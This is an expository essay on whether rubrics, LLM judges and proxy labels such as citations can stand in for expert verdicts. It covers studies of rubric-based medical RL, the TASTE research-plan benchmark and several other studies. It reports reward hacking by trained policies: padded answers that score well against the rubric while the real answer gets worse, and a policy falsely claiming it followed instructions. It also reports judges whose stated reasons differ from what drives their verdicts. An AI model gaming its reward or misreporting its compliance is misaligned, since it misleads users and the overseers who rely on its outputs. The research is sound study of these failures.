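A rubric can capture an expert's judgement only if she can state her criteria, the criteria combine by addition, the model applies them as she would, and a policy trained on the rubric does not exploit what the rubric leaves out. If all four conditions hold, the rubric's score can replace her verdict on any number of outputs.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. For example, he noted that we can recognise a face without being able to say how. Such *tacit knowledge* may matter in expert work too. An experienced researcher may sense that a plan will fail before she can explain why, and whatever she is responding to will be missing from any rubric she writes.

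Some faults are missing from a rubric only because an expert may not think of them until she sees them, which is a good reason to have her grade examples before writing criteria, as Bansal and colleagues did. Other faults are too varied to list in advance. A rubric can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way the answer might be misleading, bloated or overconfident. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,956 criteria from model-written medical and science rubrics by what they check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something had 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted material had 8.6%. In HealthBench, which physicians wrote, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%.

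This imbalance may also affect comparisons between people and models. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports OpenAI's finding that models already outperform experts at answering the benchmark's examples. Models can easily write long answers that mention everything, and a rubric that mostly rewards inclusion will favour these over a physician's brief answer.

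Tacit knowledge could be tested for by showing the expert pairs of outputs with equal rubric scores. If the rubric captured her whole standard, she would have no consistent preference between them. If she had one and could explain it, her explanation could become a new criterion. If she could not explain it, that would be evidence of tacit knowledge. A learned judge trained on her choices might still pick up the pattern, because training requires only her verdicts. Tacit knowledge is therefore a strong objection to relying on a rubric alone, but no reason to think that a model cannot learn her judgement in some other way.

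### Why adding up the points can fail

The bicarbonate example showed how an answer can make up for a dangerous recommendation with easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether training encourages this. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics that added up points in the usual way. The model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the team had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying the referral in verbose text.

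When a rubric adds up the scores for each item, a reminder to drink water may earn as much as the right decision about going to hospital, and it is far easier to produce. This incentive was visible before training began. When the researchers edited the original model's answers to name an extra item without discussing it, the reward rose by 7.3 points, but it fell by only 0.9 when they deleted the key recommendation.

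Their remedy is to put related criteria into groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them:

score = Σ (group weight × product of the marks in the group) / Σ (group weights)

Each mark is 1 if the answer satisfies a criterion or avoids a penalty, and 0 otherwise, so one failure makes the product zero. Suppose the bicarbonate rubric has two groups. The first, worth 10 points, covers the safe dose, its explanation and the penalty. The second, worth 13 points, covers the calculation and the patient's condition. Answer B passes only the first group, so it scores 10/23, or 0.43. Answer A scores zero because it fails the first group and also fails a criterion in the second by never noting the lower dose.

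Grouping the original criteria word for word raised the trained policy's score on the consensus criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score raised it to 36.7. Cutting the answers' length by 42% had almost no effect. Adding up the criteria therefore accounts for only about a third of the 28-point loss, or slightly more, and the best of these policies still scored far below the untrained model's 54.1. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the answers on both sets of criteria, and no clinician took part.

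Adding up rubric points isn't always harmful. In creative writing, the same kind of training raised the policy's score for appropriateness by 16 points, though the researchers could not establish why. Adding them up seems riskiest in fields such as medicine, where one wrong decision can make the rest of an answer worthless.

### A judge that accepts half a criterion

One criterion in the rubric requires an answer to show the calculation and then note the lower dose. Answer A only shows the calculation, so it should get no points for that criterion. If a lenient judge gives it the 3 points anyway, its score under addition rises to 12/22 (0.55) and it overtakes answer B. Grouping would not help, because answer A would pass the second group and score 13/23 (0.57).

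This was the most common mistake that Mahmoud and colleagues found. They trained Qwen policies on medical and science rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three larger models from different companies then checked the marks. Across the main training runs, the judges gave credit 53,447 times for criteria that all three checkers marked as unmet. In about a third of these cases, the answer met only part of the criterion, and in another fifth it was only on the right topic.

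GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, performed worse during training than its earlier accuracy suggested. On the untrained policy's medical answers, it agreed with the majority of the checkers on 83% of criteria. But as training went on, the share of newly earned credits that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, which had agreed with the checkers on 92% of criteria, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

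Programs can take over some of the marking. In one of Liu and Wang's examples, a user wanted the letter p to appear at least 15 times. ReVeR's judge counted with a short program and chose the answer with 16. A judge that could only read chose the answer with 13 every time. A policy trained against the second kind of judge learned to say it had followed the instructions. It explicitly claimed this in 56 of its 541 answers on an instruction-following test, while the original model did so in one. The share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. But a program cannot check whether an explanation is sound or a referral is clear, and developers want experts for criteria like these.

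### What a policy learns from the gaps

Marking answers accurately does not make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three large models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against the original model's answers. The large models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

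In their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. A rubric that mostly rewards answers for what they include could explain this, although the study did not test that explanation by changing the balance of criteria.

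These results are the closest evidence so far of policies that satisfy a rubric but not the expert. The evidence is indirect because every comparison used models in place of experts. A physician might overlook the extra length, or might penalize the errors even more heavily than the models did.

A developer can detect some of these problems without an expert. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the three checkers' scores peaked, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop training.

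With the stronger judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the large models judging without the rubric preferred the original model. The measure can show that a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric is incomplete. To find the missing criteria, the expert has to read the policy's current answers without consulting the rubric. She could then add criteria between rounds of training, as Ye and Benton updated their judges.

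## Judging research: few expert verdicts against many citations

Having an expert reread a policy's answers is the surest way to find what a rubric leaves out, but it uses up the time the rubric was meant to save. Scientists already produce a record of what they value that takes far less of their time to collect. They cite some papers hundreds of times and others never, score conference submissions, and choose what to work on next. These are *proxy labels*, which stand in for an expert's verdict. If a judge could learn most of what it needs from them, the expert might have to give only a few verdicts.

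Research judgement is a good test of this idea because citation records cover millions of papers and experts have also carefully compared research plans.

### How ten researchers judged 135 plans

The careful comparisons come from the TASTE benchmark. Baig and colleagues began with 93 plans that full-time researchers wrote for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have prompted those plans and wrote 80 new plans for each question. Several rounds of filtering, which favoured plans resembling the human ones, left three plans for each of 45 questions.

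Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged these 135 plans. For each question, four of them read the plans individually, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their verdicts. So for every verdict, two other researchers had judged the same plans but taken no part in the discussion behind it. The table shows how often those two agreed with the verdict.

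| Confidence in the verdict | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All verdicts | 53% | 49% |

Discussion made the researchers agree more only on verdicts they held with strong confidence, so the improvement from 53% to 68% required both discussing the comparisons and keeping only the confident verdicts. Perhaps defending a choice to a colleague gives a researcher a better idea of whether it is sound, which would make their confidence more informative. Averaging the two partners' scores from before the discussion gave only 57%. But the 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, so part of the rise could be chance.

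The team recorded the discussions, and a language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. About a third came from problems that a conversation can fix. One researcher had misread the plan (17%) or did not know about earlier work (9%), or both found the text confusing (6%). Another 44% came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalise, or from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. In one case, two researchers discussed a plan to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) leave detectable traces. One liked it as a simple first step, and the other thought it did little more than restate the question. They understood each other and kept their rankings, so more discussion would not have given a judge a single standard to learn.

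Each label in the benchmark comes from one researcher. The filters for strong confidence and a two-point gap left 166 pairs, but a single plan appeared in 40 of them, so the team capped each plan at ten appearances. The final 92 pairs cover 50 plans, and most compare plans written for different questions. Usually no outside researcher had judged both plans in such a pair, so the team estimated agreement, at 77%, by taking an outside score for each plan separately. The estimate would have been between 70% and 82% if the team had dropped different pairs to meet the cap.

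Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so TASTE mostly measures whether a model can predict those two people's firm opinions, on pairs where their colleagues tend to agree with them.

An earlier round of comparisons, without discussion or confidence ratings, shows why the filtering was worthwhile. Researchers agreed with one another only about half the time, so their verdicts could hardly have revealed a difference in quality between Claude's plans and rewritten human plans. They preferred Claude's plans about half the time, but this is little evidence that the two sets were equally good.

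### How well models predict the researchers' choices

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. For the main scores, each model read the researchers' rubric and estimated the probability that a particular researcher had preferred one plan to the other. The team averaged the estimates over both orders of the plans, because swapping the order changed some models' estimates by as much as 25 percentage points.

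Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot 59%, and xAI's Grok 4.5 58%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model and the oldest of the 19, scored 56%. Claude Opus 5, the newest, scored 51%, all three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 48%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41%.

Guessing on 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard error of about five points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% about half the time. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that any of the models can judge research plans.

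The evidence for Fable 5 is somewhat better. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored plans one at a time. No other model improved with more reasoning in both formats. Fable 5 also scored 62% on the 52 pairs that don't include any of the four most frequent plans. The researchers' own agreement on those pairs was about 70%, so the difference between Fable 5 and a human expert on them is too small to measure reliably.

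The team also varied what the models read before judging.

| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |

The rubric helped Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 a lot but made almost no difference to Kimi K3. The examples were the researchers' scores, rankings and comments on 30 of the 45 questions. Adding them to the rubric raised Kimi K3 to 66%, the best result in the table, but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%.

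The models' justifications contain shortcuts that may explain why examples were unreliable. One justification described a researcher as giving mostly 3s, marking down plans that depend on synthetic data, and having given a 2 to a plan with a similar structure. The model then chose the plan that better fitted this profile.

Models also misapplied the rubric. The team considered all the answers adequate, so it instructed models not to focus on how well a plan answered its question. When both plans answered the same question, models still based 42% of their justifications on this, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question from five of the models raised their accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. Developers can correct this kind of error without paying for more expert verdicts.

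The models also seemed to value different qualities from the researchers. The team asked five models which plan in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' ratings of importance correlated strongly with their own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Their ratings of novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with their own. The models could apparently recognise novelty, which the researchers valued, but gave it almost no weight. If so, a few dozen verdicts might be enough to correct the weight, which is much easier than teaching a model to recognise novelty. There were only 50 plans, however, so the link between novelty and the researchers' choices may not hold elsewhere.

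### Learning from 720,000 citation comparisons

Nobody trained a model on the TASTE verdicts, and 92 pairs would be few to train on. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, avoided the shortage by using citations. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million preprints published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and chose a paper. It was trained with GRPO and rewarded automatically for choosing the more cited one.

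A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 new pairs of papers. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first paper would score zero. Some of the improvement may therefore come from greater consistency. Consistency must account for much of the improvement in the smallest model in the study, which went from 5.3% to 61.9%.

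The judge might have succeeded by memorising which papers became famous, so Tong and colleagues tested it on papers from 2025, after the period its training pairs covered. Training raised its accuracy on these from 71.7% to 83.1%, almost the same gain as before. The improvement also held for papers published after the underlying Qwen model came out, which could not have been in its pretraining data. Training still added 8 to 12 points when the team compared papers linked to the same computer scientist or papers on closely matched topics, so the judge had learned more than which authors and subjects attract citations.

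Some of what the model learned from citations also applied to other measures of quality. On pairs of submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, its accuracy at predicting which paper had the higher review scores rose from 76.8% to 88.5%. This is the study's best evidence that a model can learn something about expert verdicts from citations, because the reviewers were researchers who had read the papers.

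Transfer between fields was less consistent. Training the 30-billion-parameter model only on computer science raised its accuracy in physics by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 when the training included physics. For an older Qwen model of similar size, training on computer science alone worked as well as training on every field.

However, the model may have needed less training than the number of pairs suggests. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6% on the main test, which is too close to 82.7% to distinguish on 1,000 pairs. Either it had already learned what makes a paper popular, or its training data included information about the papers' later reception. Accuracy in the trained models grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the data. That is feasible with citations but not with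 specialists who spend minutes on each plan.

### Who judged the new ideas

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of their judge to train a policy that reads a paper and proposes follow-up research. For each paper, the policy wrote several ideas and the judge compared every pair. An idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won.

After training, the 30-billion-parameter policy's ideas beat the untrained policy's 81.5% of the time. Three large language models decided by majority vote which idea had the higher potential impact. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas, and that the vote may not reflect the ideas' real impact.

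A comparison in the study also suggests that citations account for only part of the improvement. When the team used the same small judge without citation training, the policy still won 73.0% of contests. A policy no better than the original would have won half, so the untrained judge produced 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement. On papers published later in 2025, it produced 20.5 of 33. Much of the gain therefore came from training the policy to win comparisons judged by a language model, and other language models then favoured the results. These win rates don't measure whether researchers would want to pursue more of the ideas.

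### What the community's choices measure

Citations show how much later work used a paper, which only partly reflects its quality. Researchers cite a dataset because they used it, a survey because it saves them a page of background, and a mistaken paper to correct it. A study showing that a popular method is useless may get few citations because it ends the line of research that would have cited it. Some important papers are also ignored for years, as Tong and colleagues point out.

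Another limitation, which matters more for judging plans, is that only finished research gets cited, and abstracts usually report that the method worked. A judge trained on abstracts has therefore seen very few projects that ran out of time, needed data nobody would release, or produced nothing worth publishing. Experts who advise on plans spend much of their effort trying to foresee such failures.

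Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, used a different record of the community's choices, the papers it published next. They gave language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with 2026 papers from the same areas. They measured the overlap in the earlier work cited, and had a language model check whether a proposal and a paper shared a problem, motivation, approach and research plan. They also measured how closely the 2026 papers matched one another, to show how close a match could reasonably be expected.

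The models' proposals reached about 26% of this human level on citations and 18% on ideas. They matched human papers on problems much more often than on approaches. In machine-learning systems, for example, Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched 10% of the 2026 papers on the problem and 0.9% on the approach when the team assigned a topic to each proposal. By comparison, 28% of those papers shared a problem with another 2026 paper and 4% shared an approach. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals still left the models far below the human level.

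Human ratings from the study suggest that a low score does not necessarily mean poor taste. Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told which were which. Llama 4 Scout, which had matched the most human ideas, received the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had matched far fewer, received the highest of any model, 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers. The reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each model, but a measure that ranked the worst-rated model first would be a dangerous reward to train on.

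Zhong and colleagues conclude that proposals with no human counterpart are weaker directions rather than opportunities the community overlooked. The reviewers did score them lower on expected success, at 47 out of 100 compared with 54 for proposals that matched a paper. But the overall ratings were almost equal, at 37.9 and 39.2, so a proposal's overall rating had little relation to whether the community went on to do something similar.

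### Why models predict citations but not the researchers' verdicts

One model picks the more cited paper 83% of the time, while the best main score on TASTE was 60%. Both results can be true because the two tasks differ, so the model that predicts citations may not have the taste that models lacked on TASTE.

A citation count combines many people's decisions, so one reader's odd preferences hardly affect it, whereas they can decide a TASTE label. The citation pairs also had a significant gap in citations and included every kind of paper. The TASTE plans all came from one model in one field, after filters had removed the weaker ones. The two-point gap ensured that one researcher saw a clear difference between the plans, but that difference may not be as visible as a major result in an abstract. Tong and colleagues also trained their judge on hundreds of thousands of labels, while the models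 on TASTE had at most a rubric and some examples.

Arithmetic shows how quickly success on a proxy can disappear. Suppose the plan that would attract more citations is also the one that a particular researcher prefers in 60% of pairs. A judge that predicts citations correctly 83% of the time agrees with her when it is right about citations and she shares the community's preference, or when it is wrong and she does not. If these are independent, it agrees with her

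0.83 × 0.60 + 0.17 × 0.40 = 0.57

of the time. A perfect predictor of citations would reach only 60%. The limit comes from the relation between the proxy and the expert, and more citation data cannot raise it.

The 60% figure is an assumption. The results on ICLR reviews suggest that citations and expert verdicts agree much more often for finished papers, especially when several reviewers' scores are combined. Running the citation-trained judge on the TASTE pairs would show how far this also holds for plans, without new expert verdicts.

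### When proxy labels reduce the number of verdicts needed

A proxy can be useful even if it often disagrees with the expert. If, in 90% of cases, it picks the plan she rejects, a few of her verdicts would reveal the pattern, and the judge could then reverse every choice. A proxy that agrees with her half the time can also help if the judge learns from it to recognise qualities that she cares about but weighs differently from the proxy.

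*When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, considers fields such as medicine, education and law, where a developer has a little expert data and much more proxy data from less reliable sources. It sets out conditions under which adding the proxy data provably reduces sample complexity, meaning the number of expert labels needed to learn the right policy to a given accuracy. It also describes how to adapt a language model to benefit from such data. Proxy data that does not meet the conditions may or may not help.

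Proxy data can narrow the million possible standards of the toy problem, much as pretraining did. Suppose a judge learns from citation data to summarise each plan by a few qualities, and only 64 of the standards can be expressed using those qualities. The minimum number of verdicts needed from an expert who is right three times in four then falls from 106 to 32.

This saving depends on three things. The summary must keep every difference between plans that affects her choice. Her choice must be easier to learn from the summary than from the full text. The judge must also have enough proxy data, about similar enough work, to learn the summary accurately. The proxy doesn't have to rank plans as she does.

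The first requirement is the easiest to violate without noticing. Suppose an expert advises teams of two people who have four months for a project. In 30% of the pairs of plans she compares, one plan needs data that such a team could never obtain, so she chooses the other. A judge trained on citations summarises plans only by novelty, generality and topic popularity. Two plans that differ only in whether the team could get the data have identical summaries, so no weights on those three qualities can make the judge prefer the feasible one.

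If the judge does no better than chance on the 30% of pairs with an impossible plan and is right on all the others, its accuracy is at most 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 85%. If the impossible plans also tend to be the more ambitious ones, the judge may get most of that 30% wrong, and its accuracy could fall close to 70%. Training a policy against this judge would make the problem worse, because the policy could raise its score by proposing ever more ambitious projects that nobody can carry out. Using the expert's verdicts to change the summary as well as the weights could fix this, but it would take many more verdicts.

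### Learning one researcher's taste

The most direct attempt to combine proxy labels with a few expert verdicts concerns the judgement of individual researchers. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to each compare 25 pairs of research plans. The method learned from 15 of each researcher's comparisons and tried to predict the other ten.

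It begins by having a language model score every plan on six qualities: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. The scores are the same for every researcher, and only the weights differ. In its simplest form, the preference for plan A over plan B is

preference = Σ weight × (score of A − score of B)

summed over the six qualities, and a positive total means that the researcher should choose A. Suppose A is two points better on novelty and B is one point better on generality. A researcher who weights the two equally, at 1 each, gets 2 − 1 = 1 and chooses A. One who gives generality a weight of 3 gets 2 − 3 = −1 and chooses B. The method can also add rules for particular circumstances, which count for or against a plan only when the plan meets their conditions.

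The starting weights and rules come from a general model of what researchers value. To build it, the team used plans reconstructed from published work whose later reception was known. A panel of language models used that later evidence to choose the better plan in each pair. Another model then predicted the panel's choices from the plans alone. When a prediction was wrong, a *teacher* model used the later evidence to revise the written rules. For example, if the predictor had given high marks for novelty to plans that merely claimed to be new, the teacher could require supporting evidence. The team rejected any rule that leaked later facts and kept a revision only if it improved predictions on other pairs. They call this *privileged hindsight distillation* because the hindsight is available in training but not when the judge evaluates a new plan.

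The full method scored 0.693, where 1 would mean predicting every choice correctly and researchers' more confident choices count for more. The best alternative scored 0.642, and the same language model scored 0.479 when simply shown the 15 comparisons. This last score is somewhat unfair to the prompted model because, as in the citation study, a prediction had to be correct whichever plan came first. A formula that scores each plan separately gives the same answer in either order, whereas a prompted model can lose points if its answer changes with the order.

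The 15 comparisons added very little. The general model scored 0.680 without them and 0.693 with them, a difference of about one pair in the 70 tested. The choice of general model mattered more, as the table shows.

| General model before adjustment | Score after 15 comparisons per researcher |
|---|---|
| Auto-J, a general-purpose judge | 0.583 |
| The citation-trained judge of Tong and colleagues | 0.644 |
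| MLR-Judge, which grades research with a rubric | 0.667 |
| The model trained with hindsight | 0.693 |

Citation training thus gave a better starting point than a general-purpose judge, but not than a rubric. With so few test pairs, only the difference between the top and bottom rows is large enough to take seriously. It is unclear how much of the best result depends on hindsight about real research and how much on the judgements of the language models that interpreted it.

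The researchers' own comparisons seem to have helped more when the starting point was worse. In a version built on a smaller language model, the score rose from 0.538 with no comparisons to 0.613 with 15, although it went up and down along the way. This is consistent with proxy labels and expert verdicts partly replacing each other. But a model that ignores who is asking cannot predict every researcher's choices, because two of the seven made opposite choices on the same pairs.

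Fan and colleagues also built the method into a system for exploring research ideas, which 20 researchers used. The system mixed the method's recommendations with those of a language model that had read the same history of choices. When the two recommended different plans, researchers engaged more with the method's plan 68% of the time, excluding ties. Again, this could come from better predicting which plans are worth reading in general as much as from learning what the individual researcher prefers.

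Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected far more verdicts from each person. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas, which five language models had written in response to 400 real requests. Three language models rated the same ideas. The team trained a separate scalar reward model on each rater's scores, then tested all five reward models on requests not used in training. The table shows how often each reward model ranked two ideas in the same order as each PhD researcher did.

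| Whose ratings the reward model learned from | Match with researcher 1 | Match with researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other researcher | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

For the first researcher, training reward models on the second's ratings worked almost as well as training them on the first's own. Language models' ratings worked much worse, and Haiku's did little better than chance for one researcher and worse than chance for the other. The reward models trained on language models' ratings also read a review of the literature, so the comparison is not exact. Still, it suggests that a colleague's verdicts may be a better proxy than a language model's, at least for these two people. The ideas came from models of very different ability, so many pairs may have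 been easier to agree on than the TASTE plans.

The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, without asking the researchers for more ratings. Another model rewrote each idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it, so that persuasive wording would not raise the score. A separate judge deducted points for faults such as false claims about earlier work or an impractical study.

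Each researcher then compared 30 ideas from their own policy with 30 from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The first researcher preferred their policy's idea 19 times and the second 17 times. Random choices would favour the policy at least this often about 10% and 29% of the time, respectively, so these results are encouraging but weak.

Gu and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of the method only with GPT-5.6 Terra as the researcher. Terra preferred ideas from the full method in 51 of 76 pairs when the alternative lacked the reward model, and in 69 of 76 when it lacked the separate quality judge. The judge's general quality checks, which required no verdicts from the target researcher, therefore contributed more than the reward model of that researcher's taste. The three language models also preferred ideas from their own policies to ideas from one another's. The two PhD researchers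 did not make that comparison, so their preference for their own policies over GPT-4.1 may reflect a taste they share.

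## Whether models learn the experts' reasons or only their verdicts

A reward model that ranks research ideas the way a particular researcher does may have learned what she looks for, or just something that correlated with it in the ideas she rated. Her verdicts are often not enough to tell which it learned.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist checks orders for a drug that the kidneys clear from the blood. She approves the full dose for patients with healthy kidneys and refuses it for the rest. In her 200 verdicts, every patient with poor kidneys happens to be over 75, and every patient with healthy kidneys is younger. A developer trains two model judges on these verdicts, and both agree with the pharmacist on all 200 orders. The kidney judge relies on the blood test for kidney function, and the age judge relies on the date of birth. When the next order is for a 35-year-old with kidney failure,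 the kidney judge refuses the full dose and the age judge approves it.

A thousand more verdicts on the same kind of patients would not have shown which judge shares the pharmacist's reason, because both judges predict the same verdict on every such order. Their predictions differ for the 35-year-old, so one verdict on that patient is enough to tell.

Four tests separate the things that people may mean when they say a judge has learned an expert's judgement.

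| Test | What the judge must do | How the age judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | Give the expert's verdict on new cases like the old ones | Passes |
| Changed fact | Still give her verdict after someone changes one relevant fact | Fails, because a worse blood test doesn't alter its verdict |
| Stated reasons | State the reasons that she would state | Passes if it has learned from her notes to write about kidneys |
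| Working reasons | Reach its verdict because of the reasons it states | Fails if it writes about kidneys, since age decides its verdict |

Each test checks something that the ones above it leave open. An age judge that wrote "the patient is young" would pass the working-reasons test but fail the stated-reasons test, so a judge must pass both before we can claim it has the expert's reasons. A judge that writes the right reasons but ignores them is harder to catch than one that writes obviously wrong reasons, as models in the TASTE study did when they justified a choice by a researcher's habit of giving 3s.

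### Rules that the experimenter wrote

Nobody can read the pharmacist's rule out of her head, so the clearest experiments start from a rule that the experimenter wrote down. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant must meet six conditions:

1. The claimant is at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man.
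2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away for an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away for an out-patient.

A program generated 2,400 claimants, half of whom qualified, and described each by 12 relevant and 52 irrelevant facts. Bench-Capon trained three small neural networks on these cases, and each network classified about 99% of 2,000 new cases correctly.

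He then applied what amounts to the changed-fact test by taking claimants who met every other condition and varying their age from 0 to 100. Two of the networks granted the benefit at almost any age. The third set the age threshold far too low, with a gap of 15 years between men and women instead of five. None of the three used the distance condition.

The networks could score so well because a claimant who failed one condition usually failed others too. The program generated the 1,200 unqualified claimants in six groups of 200, each made to fail a different condition. A network that knows four of the conditions and assumes that everyone meets the other two would catch the 800 claimants made to fail one of the four it knows. Bench-Capon estimates that the other 400 have an even chance of failing each of those four conditions. One in 16 would therefore pass all four, which leaves 25 errors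 in 2,400 cases, or about 1%.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with newer software and also used a much larger training set. Like Bench-Capon, they changed the training cases so that each unqualified claimant failed exactly one condition. The table gives their results for a network with one hidden layer, averaged over 50 runs. In the last two columns, a single condition decides every case, and guessing scores about 50%.

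| Training cases | Ordinary test cases | Age condition | Distance condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, with one or more failures each | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000, with one or more failures each | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400, with exactly one failure each | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000, with exactly one failure each | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The networks learned the neglected conditions much better from 2,400 well-chosen cases than from 50,000 ordinary ones. But a developer who had only 2,400 cases and relied on the ordinary test would have chosen the network that ignored both conditions, because it scored three points higher on that test.

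The networks could learn the two neglected conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant facts, accuracy on both rose to about 98% or more. With all six conditions present, learning these two would have improved the networks' overall accuracy very little.

Bench-Capon pointed out that this remedy requires someone to know the conditions already, since each prepared case must fail exactly one of them. He also thought that real claims might be more informative than his invented ones, because people with no chance of a benefit rarely apply, so refused claims may fail only one or two conditions. By the same reasoning, an expert's verdicts on work that narrowly fails should show more about her reasons than her verdicts on hopeless work.

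The same thing happened with a real law. Steging and colleagues wrote out the Dutch rules on when a person must pay for damage, which depend on ten yes/no facts and so allow 1,024 different cases. Networks trained on 500 cases scored 98 to 99% on ordinary test cases. The team then tested them on cases in which the outcome depended only on whether the act could be imputed to the person, meaning roughly whether he was answerable for it. They report that the networks still predicted that he must pay in 87.5% of the cases where he was not answerable. The accuracy they give for this test, 91 to 94%, implies a lower figure, between about half and three-quarters, but either figure means that the networks often failed to apply this condition.

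Two years later, Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, studied the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. Legal experts had helped to set out the law as 32 yes/no facts bearing on five issues, and a program generated the cases. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, a network scored 99.5 overall but 93.1 and 94.9 on the two most complicated issues. Training on cases with a single failed issue raised those two scores to 98.3 and 99.1. The benefit was largest when the training set was small, as it is when someone has to pay for each verdict.

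These are small networks of an old kind, with fewer than 2,000 connections in the welfare experiments, and they started with no knowledge. A language model has already learned from text that pensions depend on age and that kidney disease affects drug doses, so it may favour the right condition before it is trained on any verdicts. That should make the error rarer, but both judges would still score equally well on the training cases, which is what causes the error.

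### Matching a judge's reasons with a person's

The stated-reasons test needs written reasons from both the judge and a person. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from HelpSteer3, a collection of paired answers with human annotators' comparisons and explanations. They used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points, such as "the answer exceeds the length limit", and drop vague remarks. They checked 93 results by hand and kept cases with three to seven points.

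Each judge then had to list its own reasons, in order of importance, before giving a verdict. Another language model matched the two lists. It could match each of the judge's reasons with only one human reason, so a single broad remark could not earn credit for several. The team calls the resulting measure *rationale consistency*:

rationale consistency = average over cases of (human reasons matched / human reasons given)

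In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, each under 100 characters, that included the idea of playing in advance. The human annotator preferred answer B and made four points about the answers. Answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the length limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. The larger model, o3, identified three of the four points and scored 0.75. The smaller model, o3-mini, scored zero. It praised B's emoji, its clear labels and its heading, which described the ads as under 100 characters, but it did not count the characters.

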